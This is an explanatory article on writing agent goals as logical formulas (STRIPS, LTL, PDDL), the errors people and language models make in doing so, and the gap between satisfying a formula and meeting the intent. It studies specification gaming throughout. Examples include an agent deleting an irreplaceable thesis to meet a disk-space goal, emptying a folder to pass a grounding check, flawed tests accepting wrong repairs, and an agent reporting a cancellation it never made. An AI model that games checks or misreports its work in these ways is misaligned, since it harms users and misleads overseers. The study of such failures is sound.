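# Goals written as logical formulas: how an agent can satisfy the formula and miss the intention

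## What a goal written in logic is

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. One way to specify the goal is to write a statement in logic that becomes true when the agent has done what it should, and is false until then. The agent looks for actions that would make the statement true, carries them out, and checks whether the statement is true. Researchers have built planners and robots like this since about 1970, and many of the automatic tests that now score AI agents on office and programming tasks work the same way.

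Writing a goal in logic is attractive because a computer can check whether a logical statement is true in a given situation without guessing what anyone meant. But the statement can also be true in situations that the person who wrote it would hate. Etzioni and Weld (1994) gave a simple example in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*. They had built a software agent that took requests in logic and worked out which UNIX and internet commands would fulfil them. Suppose someone gives it the task "Reduce disk utilization below 90%", and it succeeds by deleting files that nobody can replace.

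### States, atoms and satisfaction

A state is the world at one moment as the agent's model describes it. Anything the model leaves out is also missing from the state, however much it matters to the people involved. The disk agent needs only a very small model. The disk holds 100 GB, of which 95 GB are full: 78 GB of system files that the agent has no permission to touch, 5 GB of browser cache, 4 GB of old installers, and 8 GB of thesis files that have no other copy.

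An atom is a basic statement that is true or false in each state. Here `thesis` is true when the thesis files are on the disk, and `below90` is true when the used space divided by the capacity is less than 0.9. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) defines atoms formally by giving each one a function that takes a state and returns true or false. A state satisfies the atom if and only if the function returns true. Atoms can be combined into longer formulas with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and the truth of a formula can be computed mechanically from the truth of its parts. Many goal languages also include "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃).

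A goal formula, φ, is a logical statement that is true in exactly the states that count as achieving the goal. When φ is true in a state s, we say that s satisfies φ, written s ⊨ φ. For the disk goal, φ is the single atom `below90`. It is false in the starting state because 95/100 is more than 0.9.

A goal formula sorts states into those that satisfy it and those that do not. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) usually states an objective as a reward function instead, which assigns a number to each step, and the agent tries to make the total as large as it can. A reward function can therefore rank two outcomes that a formula treats as equal, and it always gives the agent a reason to look for a higher total.

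### How a planner uses the formula

The classic design is STRIPS, a problem solver for robots that Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described in *STRIPS* while they were still programming it. A state in STRIPS is a set of logical statements, and the goal is also a logical statement. For example, "push a box to place b" becomes ∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), which means that some object u is a box and is at b. Any box at b satisfies this formula, so if one is already there, the robot has met the goal without pushing anything.

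Each action's description gives its name, its preconditions (what must be true for the agent to take it) and its effects (a list of statements to add to the state and a list to delete). The planner starts from the initial state and applies actions whose preconditions hold until it finds a state in which a theorem prover can prove the goal formula. The plan is the sequence of actions that led to that state.

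The disk agent has one action, delete(f). Its precondition is that f is on the disk; its effects are that f is gone and the used space falls by the size of f. Deleting the cache brings the disk to 90%, deleting the installers to 91%, and deleting the thesis to 87%. Only deleting the thesis brings it below 90%, so a planner that tries shorter plans first returns delete(thesis). The owner would have much preferred a two-step plan that deletes the cache and the installers, bringing the disk to 86%, but the planner stops before reaching it.

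The planner is working as designed. Kambhampati, in *Model-Lite Planning for Autonomy in the presence of Humans*, points out that classical planning describes the initial state completely but the goal only partially. When nobody states a preference, the planner treats the user as indifferent and any feasible plan as acceptable. The formula `below90` fixes one number and leaves the rest of the disk unconstrained. Etzioni and Weld made the same point about soundness, the guarantee that a planner's plans will achieve the goal if its assumptions hold. They considered soundness insufficient because many such plans may exist with different side effects, meaning changes that the formula does not mention.

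Nilsson and Fikes adopted the convention that any fact an action's description does not name stays the same, because it would be tedious to prove after every step that each unrelated fact still holds. This saves a great deal of search, but if someone forgets to list an effect, the plan is computed as if that effect does not happen.

Planners today mostly read tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation that puts the kinds of object and the available actions in one file and the initial state and goal in another. Language models can read it too. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in this notation and checked every proposed plan with VAL, a plan validator. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best classical planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced every name with a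 random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, so names evidently help a language model a little, but it can plan well without them. The change makes no difference to a classical planner, which doesn't use the meaning of names. If the word "thesis" suggests to a human reader that those files are valuable, a classical planner will take that value into account only if the formula expresses it.

### Goals about the whole course of events

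A formula about the last state cannot express "never let the disk fill up" or "make a copy before deleting anything". For that one needs statements about traces, where a trace is a sequence of states. (Some authors, Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, among them, say "path" for the sequence of states and keep "trace" for the list of atoms true at each step. For a formula the two come to the same thing, since it depends on a state only through its atoms.)

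The usual language for traces is linear temporal logic, or LTL. It goes back to *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977). Pnueli wanted to prove properties of programs such as operating systems, which are not supposed to halt and so have no final result to inspect. He identified two basic kinds of property, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that something holds throughout the run. Eventuality means that one situation guarantees another will follow, as when every request for a resource eventually gets an answer. LTL has four operators that matter here. In the table, a number is the percentage of the disk in use, and `copied` is true when a second copy of the thesis exists elsewhere.

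| Operator | Meaning | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next: X `below90` | true in the second state | 95, 87, 87 | 95, 90, 86 |
| Eventually: F `below90` | true in some state | 95, 90, 86 | 95, 91, 90 |
| Always: G `thesis` | true in every state | thesis present, present, present | present, present, gone |
| Until: `thesis` U `copied` | the first holds at least until the second does, and the second does come true | thesis; thesis; thesis and copy; copy alone | thesis; thesis; neither |

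Only two of the four operators, X and U, are needed, because the other two can be defined from them. If the states of a trace are s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the trace satisfies X p if p holds in s₁. It satisfies p U q if q holds in some state sᵢ and p holds in every state before sᵢ. F p is defined as "true U p", and G p as ¬F¬p, which means that p holds in every state.

In logic, "until" requires more than the English word may suggest. Under the definition in *LeanLTL* (2025), p U q holds only if q eventually happens, so a trace in which the thesis stays on the disk and nobody ever copies it does not satisfy `thesis` U `copied`. When a trace ends, its last state has no next state, so LTL on finite traces (LTLf) has a strong "next", which is false in the last state, and a weak "next", which is true there.

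"Always" and "eventually" keep their everyday sense. Looking back on *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'*, Leslie Lamport gave the example that if it doesn't always rain, then it eventually stops. He noticed that most computer scientists took "not always" to mean "might possibly fail". That reading involves many possible futures, while an LTL formula is about one trace at a time.

### Achieving and maintaining

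The operators clearly express a distinction that software designers had long drawn informally. In *Goals*, Alspaugh (2010) gives an achieve goal the form "eventually P" and a maintain goal the form "always P". For example, bringing disk use below 90% is an achieve goal, and keeping it there is a maintain goal. An agent can drop an achieve goal once it reaches a state where P holds. If the system runs indefinitely, the agent can never drop a maintain goal as satisfied, because however long P has held, that does not prove it will continue to hold. In *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff write a wider range of agent goal types directly as LTL formulas.

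Even the disk request has several readings. In the trace 95, 86, 97, the agent clears some space and somebody then fills it again. F `below90` is true of this trace, since use dropped below 90 at one point. A classical planner's goal depends only on the last state, so it is false. G `below90` is also false, whatever the agent does, because the disk starts at 95. On a finite trace, F G `below90` ("eventually always") again depends only on the last state, while on an infinite one it means that the disk stays below 90 from some point on. The English sentence doesn't show which reading its author intended, and quite possibly the author never thought about it.

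Alspaugh also distinguishes hard goals, which are either satisfied or not, from soft goals, which can only be satisfied to a degree. He suspects that the vast majority of goals are soft, which raises a difficulty for the whole approach. The disk owner, for example, presumably wants enough free space to work in, and somebody had to choose the figure of 90 to turn that into a yes-or-no question.

### The intended set, false accepts and false rejects

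An outcome is a state or a trace, depending on what the formula is about. The intended set, I, contains the outcomes that the people who wrote the goal would accept, and A contains the outcomes that satisfy the formula φ. A false accept is an outcome that satisfies φ but that those people would not accept, so the set of false accepts is A \ I (everything in A that is outside I). A false reject is an outcome that they would accept but that does not satisfy φ, so the set of false rejects is I \ A.

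| What the disk agent does | Disk use | φ = `below90` | Owner's view | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the cache and the installers | 86% | true | fine | correct accept |
| Deletes the thesis | 87% | true | disaster | false accept |
| Deletes the cache only | 90% | false | good enough | false reject |
| Does nothing | 95% | false | not done | correct reject |

A single flaw in a formula can make it both reject correct behavior and accept incorrect behavior. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that language models had written to judge whether a web agent had finished its task. One task was to assign an item to a colleague without changing the item's status. One judging program checked that the status was Active, because that was the item's status when the model wrote the program. When the item started as Dormant, the program failed an agent that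 left the status alone and passed one that changed it to Active.

Nobody has the intended set of outcomes written down. If they did, they could use it as the goal. Mostly, people recognize an acceptable outcome when they see it. So the usual way to test a formula is to think of outcomes and check whether the ones that satisfy it are the ones people would accept, which works only for the outcomes someone thinks of.

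False accepts matter more as an agent searches more widely. An author who thinks of a false accept will normally fix the formula, so the ones that remain are those nobody thought of. An agent that tries only the obvious ways to do a task will rarely reach them, but one that works through everything its actions allow is more likely to. Even on the toy disk, with three deletable items, the agent can reach eight states. φ is true in five of them, and the thesis is gone in four of those five. If the agent had a full command line instead of one action, nobody could list all the states it could reach.

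After a false reject, the agent loses one good option and moves on to another if there is one, but a false accept ends the search and the agent reports success.

Human review does not reliably catch such flaws. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of SWE-bench, a benchmark on which agents repair real software and a repair counts if it passes a set of tests. Ninety-three developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid repairs. The benchmark's makers then drew a cleaned-up set of 500 from the tasks that passed. A year later, 26 of those 500 still had tests that accepted wrong repairs. Zhang and colleagues warn that a system that improves itself against such a test optimises the flaw rather than the task.

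False rejects can do harm, though. An agent that is told its task is unfinished keeps working, and if the task is already finished, further work can only damage it. In experiments by Ning and colleagues, a program that was checking for an out-of-date identity rejected completed work, and the agent, told only to continue, spoiled it. They tested 44 pairings of judging programs with agents' runs, each with two saved starting points. Both starting points led to correct delivery in 32 of the 33 pairings where the program judged every test outcome correctly, but in only 1 of the 11 where it made any error.

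A cleverer agent may also be better at guessing what people want. Etzioni and Weld hoped for something like this and designed their agent to treat a request as a clue to the person's goal rather than a full specification of it. This may well work, but the agent's judgement would then be keeping the thesis safe, with no help from the formula or its guarantees.

### Where such goals are in use, and where they can fail

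Formal goals are traditionally used in planners and robots. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, studies agents that learn by trial and error to make an LTL formula true with the highest possible probability. He argues for formulas because a task such as patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles is hard to express as a reward, which people find hard to read and which may not match the true objective.

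Controller synthesis computes the controller from the formula. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) uses the standard setup, in which the agent controls some atoms and the environment controls the rest. The synthesis program searches for a strategy that makes the formula true whatever the environment does. For the disk agent, the environment would include colleagues who keep saving large files. Few goals can be achieved against every conceivable environment, so engineers often add assumptions about it. The specification consists of the formula, these assumptions and any constraints.

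Proof assistants such as Lean, which check mathematical proofs by computer, roughly fit the pattern. The goal is the statement of a theorem, and the agent must produce a proof that the software accepts. There is no disk to damage, but the statement can still differ from the theorem somebody had in mind.

The newest use, now very common, is the end-state test for software agents, in which a program inspects what the agent left behind after it stops. For the business platforms in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), the test queries the live system or its database for the records that should now exist, regardless of how the agent produced them. The test also runs once before the agent starts, to check that the task doesn't already pass, as it would with the box that was already at b. The database is a better guide than the agent's own messages because, as Zhang and colleagues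 point out, an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

In all these settings a goal passes through four steps, and it can go wrong at any of them. The first is writing, where someone turns the intention into a formula and has to pick a number like 90 or choose between F and G. The second is grounding, which links the atoms to the sensors or data that decide whether they are true. Etzioni and Weld's request form for sending out budget memos excluded drafts by testing whether the file contained the string "draft", so it would have left out a final memo that mentioned last month's draft. The third is satisfying, where the agent searches for a way to make φ true and may find delete(thesis). The fourth is checking, where a procedure or program called the checker decides whether φ now holds. The result depends a good deal on when the checker runs. In *ComponentBench*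 (2026), which tests agents on the parts of web pages, picking the right option in a menu is not enough if the page also has a Save button and the agent never presses it.

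## Turning an intention into a formula

The disk owner could have protected the thesis by writing `below90` ∧ `thesis` if they had thought of the danger. Other formulas are harder to correct. The logic may be unable to express the intention, or the author may misread an operator and write a formula that means something else. Authors also leave out conditions because they mistakenly expect the agent to respect them anyway.

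### What the language cannot express

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formalisms, or ways of stating an objective, by the rankings of policies they can produce. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and it may assign a probability to each action. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can.

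An LTL formula ranks policies by the probability that the resulting trace satisfies it. Ordinary rewards rank them by the expected total reward, with later steps counting for less. Six of the 17 are enough to see how the rest of the comparison goes:

| Way of stating the objective | What determines a policy's rank | Which others here it can express |
|---|---|---|
| LTL formula | probability that the trace satisfies it | none |
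| Ordinary rewards | expected discounted total | none |
| Reward machine | the same, but rewards can also depend on a finite memory of earlier steps | ordinary rewards |
| Any function from traces to numbers | its expected value | LTL, ordinary rewards, reward machines |
| Any function from probability distributions over traces to numbers | its value for the policy's own distribution | everything higher in the table |
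| Direct ranking | someone lists the policies in order | everything |

Some goals can be expressed either in LTL or with ordinary rewards, but each can also express goals that the other cannot. If the environment and the policies are deterministic, each policy produces one trace, and the formula is either true or false of it. Each policy therefore scores 1 or 0, so a formula cannot put three policies in strict order. The disk owner prefers clearing the cache and the installers to clearing only the cache, and prefers either to deleting the thesis. One formula can separate deleting the thesis from the other two outcomes, and another can pick out the best outcome, but no single formula can distinguish all three. Rewards of 10, 8 and −1,000 can, and they also record how much worse deleting the thesis is.

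Absolute prohibitions are hard to express with ordinary rewards. Suppose an agent runs forever and at each step deletes the thesis with probability ε. The thesis survives n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero unless ε is exactly zero. So G `thesis` gives a score of 1 to the policy with ε = 0 and a score of 0 to all the others. A reward function that produced the same ranking would have to give every policy with ε above zero the same value, c. But expected discounted reward changes continuously with the policy, so as ε shrinks to zero, the value must approach that of the policy with ε = 0. That policy must therefore also have value c, which ties it with the rest. Subramani and colleagues prove the general result that reward functions and reward machines can only produce continuous scores, while LTL can produce discontinuous ones.

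The jump may not be desirable, because under G `thesis`, an agent that would lose the thesis once in a million steps ranks no better than one that would lose it tomorrow.

Trade-offs cause a related problem. Suppose the agent has no permission to delete the installers. Clearing the cache gets the disk only to 90%, so nothing the agent can do satisfies `below90` ∧ `thesis`. Every policy now scores 0, and the formula doesn't rank clearing the cache above deleting the thesis. The owner could supply weaker formulas as fallbacks, but would then have to rank them, and no single formula contains that ranking.

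A more surprising gap is that LTL cannot express "good enough". Someone might want a job done with at least a certain probability and not care whether the probability is any higher. Subramani and colleagues prove that no function from traces to numbers can express this indifference, so ordinary rewards cannot express it either. An agent that maximises the probability of φ always prefers 99.9% to 99%, even if the extra effort harms things that φ leaves out.

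Subramani and colleagues chose to rank every policy because a trained agent often fails to find the best one, and the order among the others then determines what it learns. One can object that the owner only needs the good policies at the top, and this objection is stronger for a classical planner, which either returns a plan that reaches the goal or doesn't. A richer formalism is not an easy fix, since Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive ones are too hard to optimise in general.

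### Mistakes about the logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying how people misunderstand LTL after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor an audience that knew some LTL spotted it.

The research team ran four rounds of questions over two years. In the first, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions and answered each other's, which showed the team which questions confused people most. The team then gave a selection of these to 57 students the following year, to 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and to 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light, but the last group's were about a locomotive.

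| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 64 misconceptions in 513 answers | 4 in 116 | 14 in 99 |

(The bottom row counts answers that revealed a recognised misconception, so it is not quite an error rate.)

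Writing formulas was clearly the hardest task, and it is the one that whoever writes a goal has to do. The sentences were short, and each had a correct translation. The participants had no tool for trying out their formulas, which probably made the results worse than they would be at work. But a tool compares a formula with a system, so it won't detect a mistake that the same person has built into both.

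The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Someone who wants the thesis to stay on the disk might write `thesis` where G `thesis` is needed. A formula with no temporal operator applies only to the first state, so `thesis` is true of a trace in which the agent deletes the thesis one step later.

Other errors are harder to see. One question asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. Greenman and colleagues quote these two wrong answers, written here in symbols:

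- A: F(Red ∧ X G ¬Red), or "at some point Red is on, and from the next state it is always off".
- B: (¬Red U Red) ∧ F(Red → X G ¬Red), or "Red is off until it comes on, and at some point, if Red is on, it is always off from the next state".

A correct answer is C: ¬Red U (Red ∧ X G ¬Red). In the table the last state of each trace repeats forever.

| Red light | On in exactly one state? | A | B | C |
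|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, on, off, off | yes | true | true | true |
| on, off, on, off | no | true | true | false |
| off, on, on, on | no | false | true | false |

The trace on, off, on, off satisfies formula A, which needs only one state where the light is on and never comes on again. The third state meets that condition, and A does not rule out the earlier flash. People who write A seem to read "eventually" as "the first time that". Twelve students in the second round, three in the fourth and two researchers in formal methods made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

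They explain B by saying that its two halves can refer to different moments when the light is on. That is true, but the arrow makes B even weaker. "If Red is on, then …" is true in any state where Red is off, so one such state satisfies the whole second half. B is therefore true in the trace off, on, on, on, where the light comes on and never goes off again.

Sometimes the notation contributes to the error. The students used Electrum, which replaces the LTL symbols with English words and used "after" for "next". Some of them wrote `Red after (not Red)`, following English usage. But in Electrum "after" applies only to what follows it, and the software read a space between two terms as "and", so it accepted the formula with a different meaning. The researchers renamed the operator "next_state" for the next round of students, which seemed to help. The board of Alloy, the modelling tool that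 Electrum extends, agreed to allow the implicit "and" only at line breaks. The same formula will then produce a syntax error, which will alert the person writing it.

Participants did better at reading formulas, but that alone does not make people good judges of a finished specification. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who spoke aloud wrongly thought at some point that p U q ("p until q") can be true if q never happens.

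### Handing the translation to a language model

An author who doesn't know the logic can describe the goal in English and let a language model write the formula. The model's output can pass several tests that have little to do with its meaning. It can parse, which means it follows the rules of the notation. If it is a planning problem, it can also be solvable, which means a planner can find a plan for it. But a planner can also find a plan for a problem that differs from the one the author described, and the validator VAL will confirm that the plan is correct for that problem.

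*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the planning problem a model writes means the same as the English description it was given. The dataset has 145,918 pairs of descriptions and correct problems, about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting tiles. Many different goals can describe the same task, so comparing the text of a model's answer with the correct one is not enough. A program turns each problem into a graph of objects and facts. It adds to each goal any fact that must hold in every goal state the planner could reach, then looks for a way to match the objects that makes the two graphs identical. Of the problems GPT-4o wrote, 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct.

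GPT-4o is an old model now, and part of the gap arose because the models kept declaring types for objects in versions of the tasks that have no types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored those declarations.

The gap persists in later work, though it is smaller. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write planning problems from English descriptions. Each problem went through a parser, a check against the domain's vocabulary, a planner, VAL and an AI critic that compared it with the English. The model could try to repair a rejected answer up to twice. On 60 problems from *Planetarium*, 50% of the final answers passed every check and 27% had the right meaning. With one worked example in the prompt, the figures were 58% and 42%. Runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same broad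 pattern.

The critic was the only one of these checks that used the English description, but its verdicts were unreliable. Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 of them by hand and agreed with 13. Of the 12 problems the critic had rejected, 8 were faithful to the description. In one set of domains, repair based on such feedback lowered the share of answers that matched the reference from 67% to 57%, although that comparison is strict and may reject some answers that differ only in how they are written.

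Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, report much better results. They collected 90 informal test goals from colleagues at Filuta AI, a company that uses planners to test video games. Most of these colleagues had never written a planning goal. Six models from 2025 translated 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. The most likely reason is that these models had to write only the goal, while models in *Planetarium* also had to list every object and describe the whole starting state, and a mistake anywhere made the answer wrong.

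Half of the 90 goals could not be translated, because the domain lacked the necessary vocabulary or the goal was too vague, and the models should have said so. With an earlier prompt, they often wrote a formula anyway. Balyo and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible, but it was still the most common error, with 18 cases in 270 attempts. This error is bad because whoever wrote the goal gets a formula for a different goal, with no warning.

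Temporal logic seems harder. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 formulas, many of them far more complex than those in earlier tests. They turned the formulas into English by fixed rules and had language models paraphrase the result. A translation back into logic counted as correct if exactly the same traces satisfied it as satisfied the original formula. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 68% correct from instructions alone and 69% with examples, and success fell as the formulas became more complex. Some failures came from errors in the English. People reviewed the paraphrases that every model had failed on, and the rewriting that followed changed 29.3% of the paraphrases and raised average success by 9 to 11 percentage points. Because no model had succeeded on the reviewed sentences, correcting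 them could not lower the scores.

Results from smaller systems show that valid syntax does not guarantee correct meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator trained specifically for this task, and *LTLGuard* (2026) adds grammar rules and retrieved examples to small general models. With these additions, Mistral-7B's rate of valid syntax rose from 10% to 92.8%, but its rate of correct meaning rose only from 7.1% to about 40%.

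| Test | Translator | Parses | Passes further automatic checks | Means the right thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 94.4% (solvable) | 24.8% |
| Rosa and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, one example | – | 58% (all checks) | 42% |
| Balyo and colleagues | six models of 2025 | 1 syntax error in 540 answers | – | 92–96% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | specially trained system | 93.7% | 86.2% (some traces satisfy it, others don't) | 27.8% |
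| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B with full support | 92.8% | – | 38.5% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, with examples | – | – | 69% |

The tests differ too much to compare rows. Stronger models have appeared since, so today's figures are probably higher. Within a row, though, checks a computer can run without knowing the intention usually pass far more formulas than they should. Translating mathematics for proof assistants presents the same difficulty.

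The models' mistakes resemble those that people make. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models often wrote an "if … then" in the wrong direction. One requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else can only listen. The models tended to include only one of these two conditions.

### Leaving out what goes without saying

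Someone who knows the logic perfectly can still write the wrong goal because they are wrong about the agent. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a person who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot takes the nearest tea leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard. The person wanted good tea, but forgot to say so or never thought of the old leaves.

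In their account, a goal is a set of atoms that should be true at the end. The person states a goal G_H, and the true goal G\* contains everything in G_H and possibly more. They call G_H misaligned if the robot can produce a false accept, meaning that some sequence of its actions makes all of G_H true and leaves part of G\* false. So whether a goal is misaligned depends on what the agent can do as well as on how the goal is worded. `below90` is a good goal for a cleaning tool that can delete only caches and installers, and an owner who is used to such a tool has no reason to mention the thesis.

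This is also why asking "Is that all you want?" doesn't help much. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that nobody would think to specify that tea should contain water, because nobody imagines making it any other way. But people can answer a question about a particular fact, such as whether they would mind if the tea contained no water.

The difficulty is to ask few enough questions, and for this their method uses a plan supplied by the person. In the tea example the person tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot cannot climb ladders, so the plan is useless as instructions. But it is good evidence about the goal. The robot simulates the plan in the person's model of the robot, in which it can climb, and obtains the end state S that the person expects. Assuming the plan would achieve what the person wants if their beliefs were right, G\*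 lies somewhere between G_H and S. The robot then proceeds as follows:

1. If it cannot achieve even G_H, it reports that there is no plan.
2. If it can achieve everything in S, it does so without asking anything, since S includes whatever the person wanted.
3. Otherwise it asks about one fact in S at a time. After a "yes" it adds the fact to the goal, and gives up if it can no longer achieve the goal. After a "no" it drops the fact and tries to achieve everything that remains, including the facts it hasn't asked about. If it can, it stops asking and acts.

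The same procedure would save the thesis. Suppose the owner suggests deleting the cache, believing it takes up 10 GB when it takes up only 5 GB. The owner expects `below90` to be true, the cache to be gone, and the installers and the thesis to remain, but the agent cannot achieve all of that. If the agent asks whether the installers matter, the owner says no, and the agent deletes the cache and the installers. It doesn't need to ask about the thesis, because it keeps every expected fact that it can. If it starts with other questions, it needs at most three questions in total, leaving aside the system files it cannot touch.

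To choose its questions, the robot estimates how likely each fact is to belong to the goal. For each fact f, it adds f to G_H and finds the shortest plan in the person's model. The closer that plan is in length to the one the person gave, the more probable f is. For example, a plan that includes fetching a ladder suggests that the person wants the good leaves, because the plan could be shorter if any tea would do. The estimate is proportional to e^(−β·|difference in length|), where β is how rational the robot takes the person to be. The robot chooses questions by combining these estimates with how much each answer would reveal about whether the goal is achievable.

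In the tea example, the robot needed 4.2 questions on average. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried 25 standard planning problems, in which they deleted a random atom from the goal and corrupted a copy of the domain to represent the person's beliefs. The robot needed no questions in 13 of the 25. It avoided few questions in block-stacking problems, for example asking 6.4 on average where 7 would have covered everything. It needed the most questions in a problem about planetary rovers, about 29 out of a possible 55.

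No people took part in these tests, and the method assumes that the robot already knows what the person believes about it. This seems to me the hardest part of the problem, because a robot that knew this could often predict the misunderstanding directly. The person must also be able to offer a plan and must answer every question correctly. The diagnosis still holds without the algorithm. A goal that was safe with one agent can become misaligned when the owner upgrades to a more capable one.

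### Treating the formula as evidence

Mechergui and Sreedharan's robot, like Etzioni and Weld's agent, does not treat the stated goal as definitive. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) goes further and replaces the single formula with a list of LTL formulas, each with a probability of being the one intended. The list can come from watching people do a task or from several experts who disagree.

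Satisfying a single formula has a clear definition, but there are several reasonable ways to define how a trace satisfies a list of formulas with probabilities, and Shah and colleagues offer four. Suppose a disk agent gives probability 0.6 to the goal F `below90` and 0.4 to F `below90` ∧ G `thesis`. A formula counts as +1 if the trace satisfies it and −1 if not.

| Criterion | What the agent maximises | Delete the thesis | Delete cache and installers |
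|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | the score of the most probable formula | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum coverage | the sum of all the scores | 0 | 2 |
| Minimum regret | the sum weighted by probability | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chance constrained, 50% risk | the weighted sum over the likeliest formulas that together reach 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that minimizes regret keeps the thesis, even though it thinks the owner probably didn't ask for it to be protected, because keeping it adds no regret under the more likely formula. If the agent uses only the more likely formula, the two plans tie, and a planner that prefers short plans deletes the thesis. A chance-constrained agent has the same problem at a 50% risk limit, because it drops the formula that protects the thesis, but at 30% it has to keep both formulas.

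Shah and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that set a dinner table with eight objects. A plate, a smaller plate and a bowl had to go down in that order because they were stacked. An earlier program had inferred 25 possible formulas from 30 human demonstrations. The true formula was only the fourth most probable, and the most probable one lacked an ordering rule. An agent that followed the most probable formula broke the rules in about half of 20,000 simulated runs, while an agent that used minimum regret broke them in 3 runs.

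This makes the planning problem much larger. For each formula, the agent has to track what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. For F `copied` ∧ G `thesis`, for instance, only G `thesis` remains once a copy exists. Tracking all 25 formulas together took 3,025 states. The table has 256 states, since each of the eight objects is either in place or not, and combining the two gives 774,400 planning states. In the worst case, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of formulas. But with a permitted risk of 10%, the agent needed only 4 formulas and 449 tracking states, and it broke the rules in 5 of the 20,000 runs.

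Caution also made the robot's behavior less varied. Of the 6,720 valid orders for setting the table, the minimum-regret agent used 1,962 and the agent with a 10% risk used 4,253. This matters little when setting a table, but on other tasks the agent could be avoiding good solutions because of formulas that nobody meant.

When the formulas conflict, the choice of criterion determines which ones the agent tries to satisfy. In an example from Shah and colleagues, one formula has a probability of 0.8, and two others, with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, are compatible with each other but not with the first. Minimum regret satisfies the first formula, while maximum coverage satisfies the other two. Maximum coverage may be right if three experts each wrote one formula and deserve equal weight, but it is plainly wrong if the probabilities are about what one person meant.

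The agent is also maximising a number again. Shah and colleagues show that their construction is a reward machine, so it can express degrees of success that one formula cannot, but the owner can no longer infer from a high score that the agent has met any particular goal. The method also depends on which formulas are in the list. If the disk agent's list contains only formulas about free space, deleting the thesis gets the highest score under all four criteria.

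## Connecting the formula's terms to the world

Suppose the disk owner has written the better formula, `below90` ∧ `thesis`. A program still has to decide whether `thesis` is true, and perhaps it only checks for a folder called "thesis". An agent with a full command line can empty that folder without deleting it. Disk use then falls to 87% and both atoms are true, but the thesis is gone. The formula has the right structure, but the program's test for `thesis` is wrong.

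### Labelling functions

Formal work on agents usually represents grounding as a labelling function, L, which takes a state s and returns L(s), the set of atoms that are true in s. In symbols, L: S → 2^AP, where S is the set of states, AP is the set of atoms and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. With the folder test, L returns {`below90`, `thesis`} both for a disk at 86% with the thesis intact and for a disk at 87% with an empty folder, so no formula built from these two atoms can distinguish the two disks.

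An accurate label can also miss the purpose. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that starts at an entrance and can take two routes to a charging station. Its goal, F G `charging`, is to be always charging from some point on, and an adversary tries to prevent this.

If the robot goes down, each attempt reaches the charger with probability 0.9, so it will get there if it keeps trying. But the adversary can then move it to a workspace where it cannot charge, and can do so again whenever it returns. Against the worst adversary, this route satisfies the formula with probability 0. If the robot goes up, it has a 0.1 chance of getting stuck in a trap cell. That cell is labelled `charging` and the robot can never leave it, so getting stuck there guarantees that the formula is satisfied. The best strategy is therefore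 to go up, for the chance of getting stuck.

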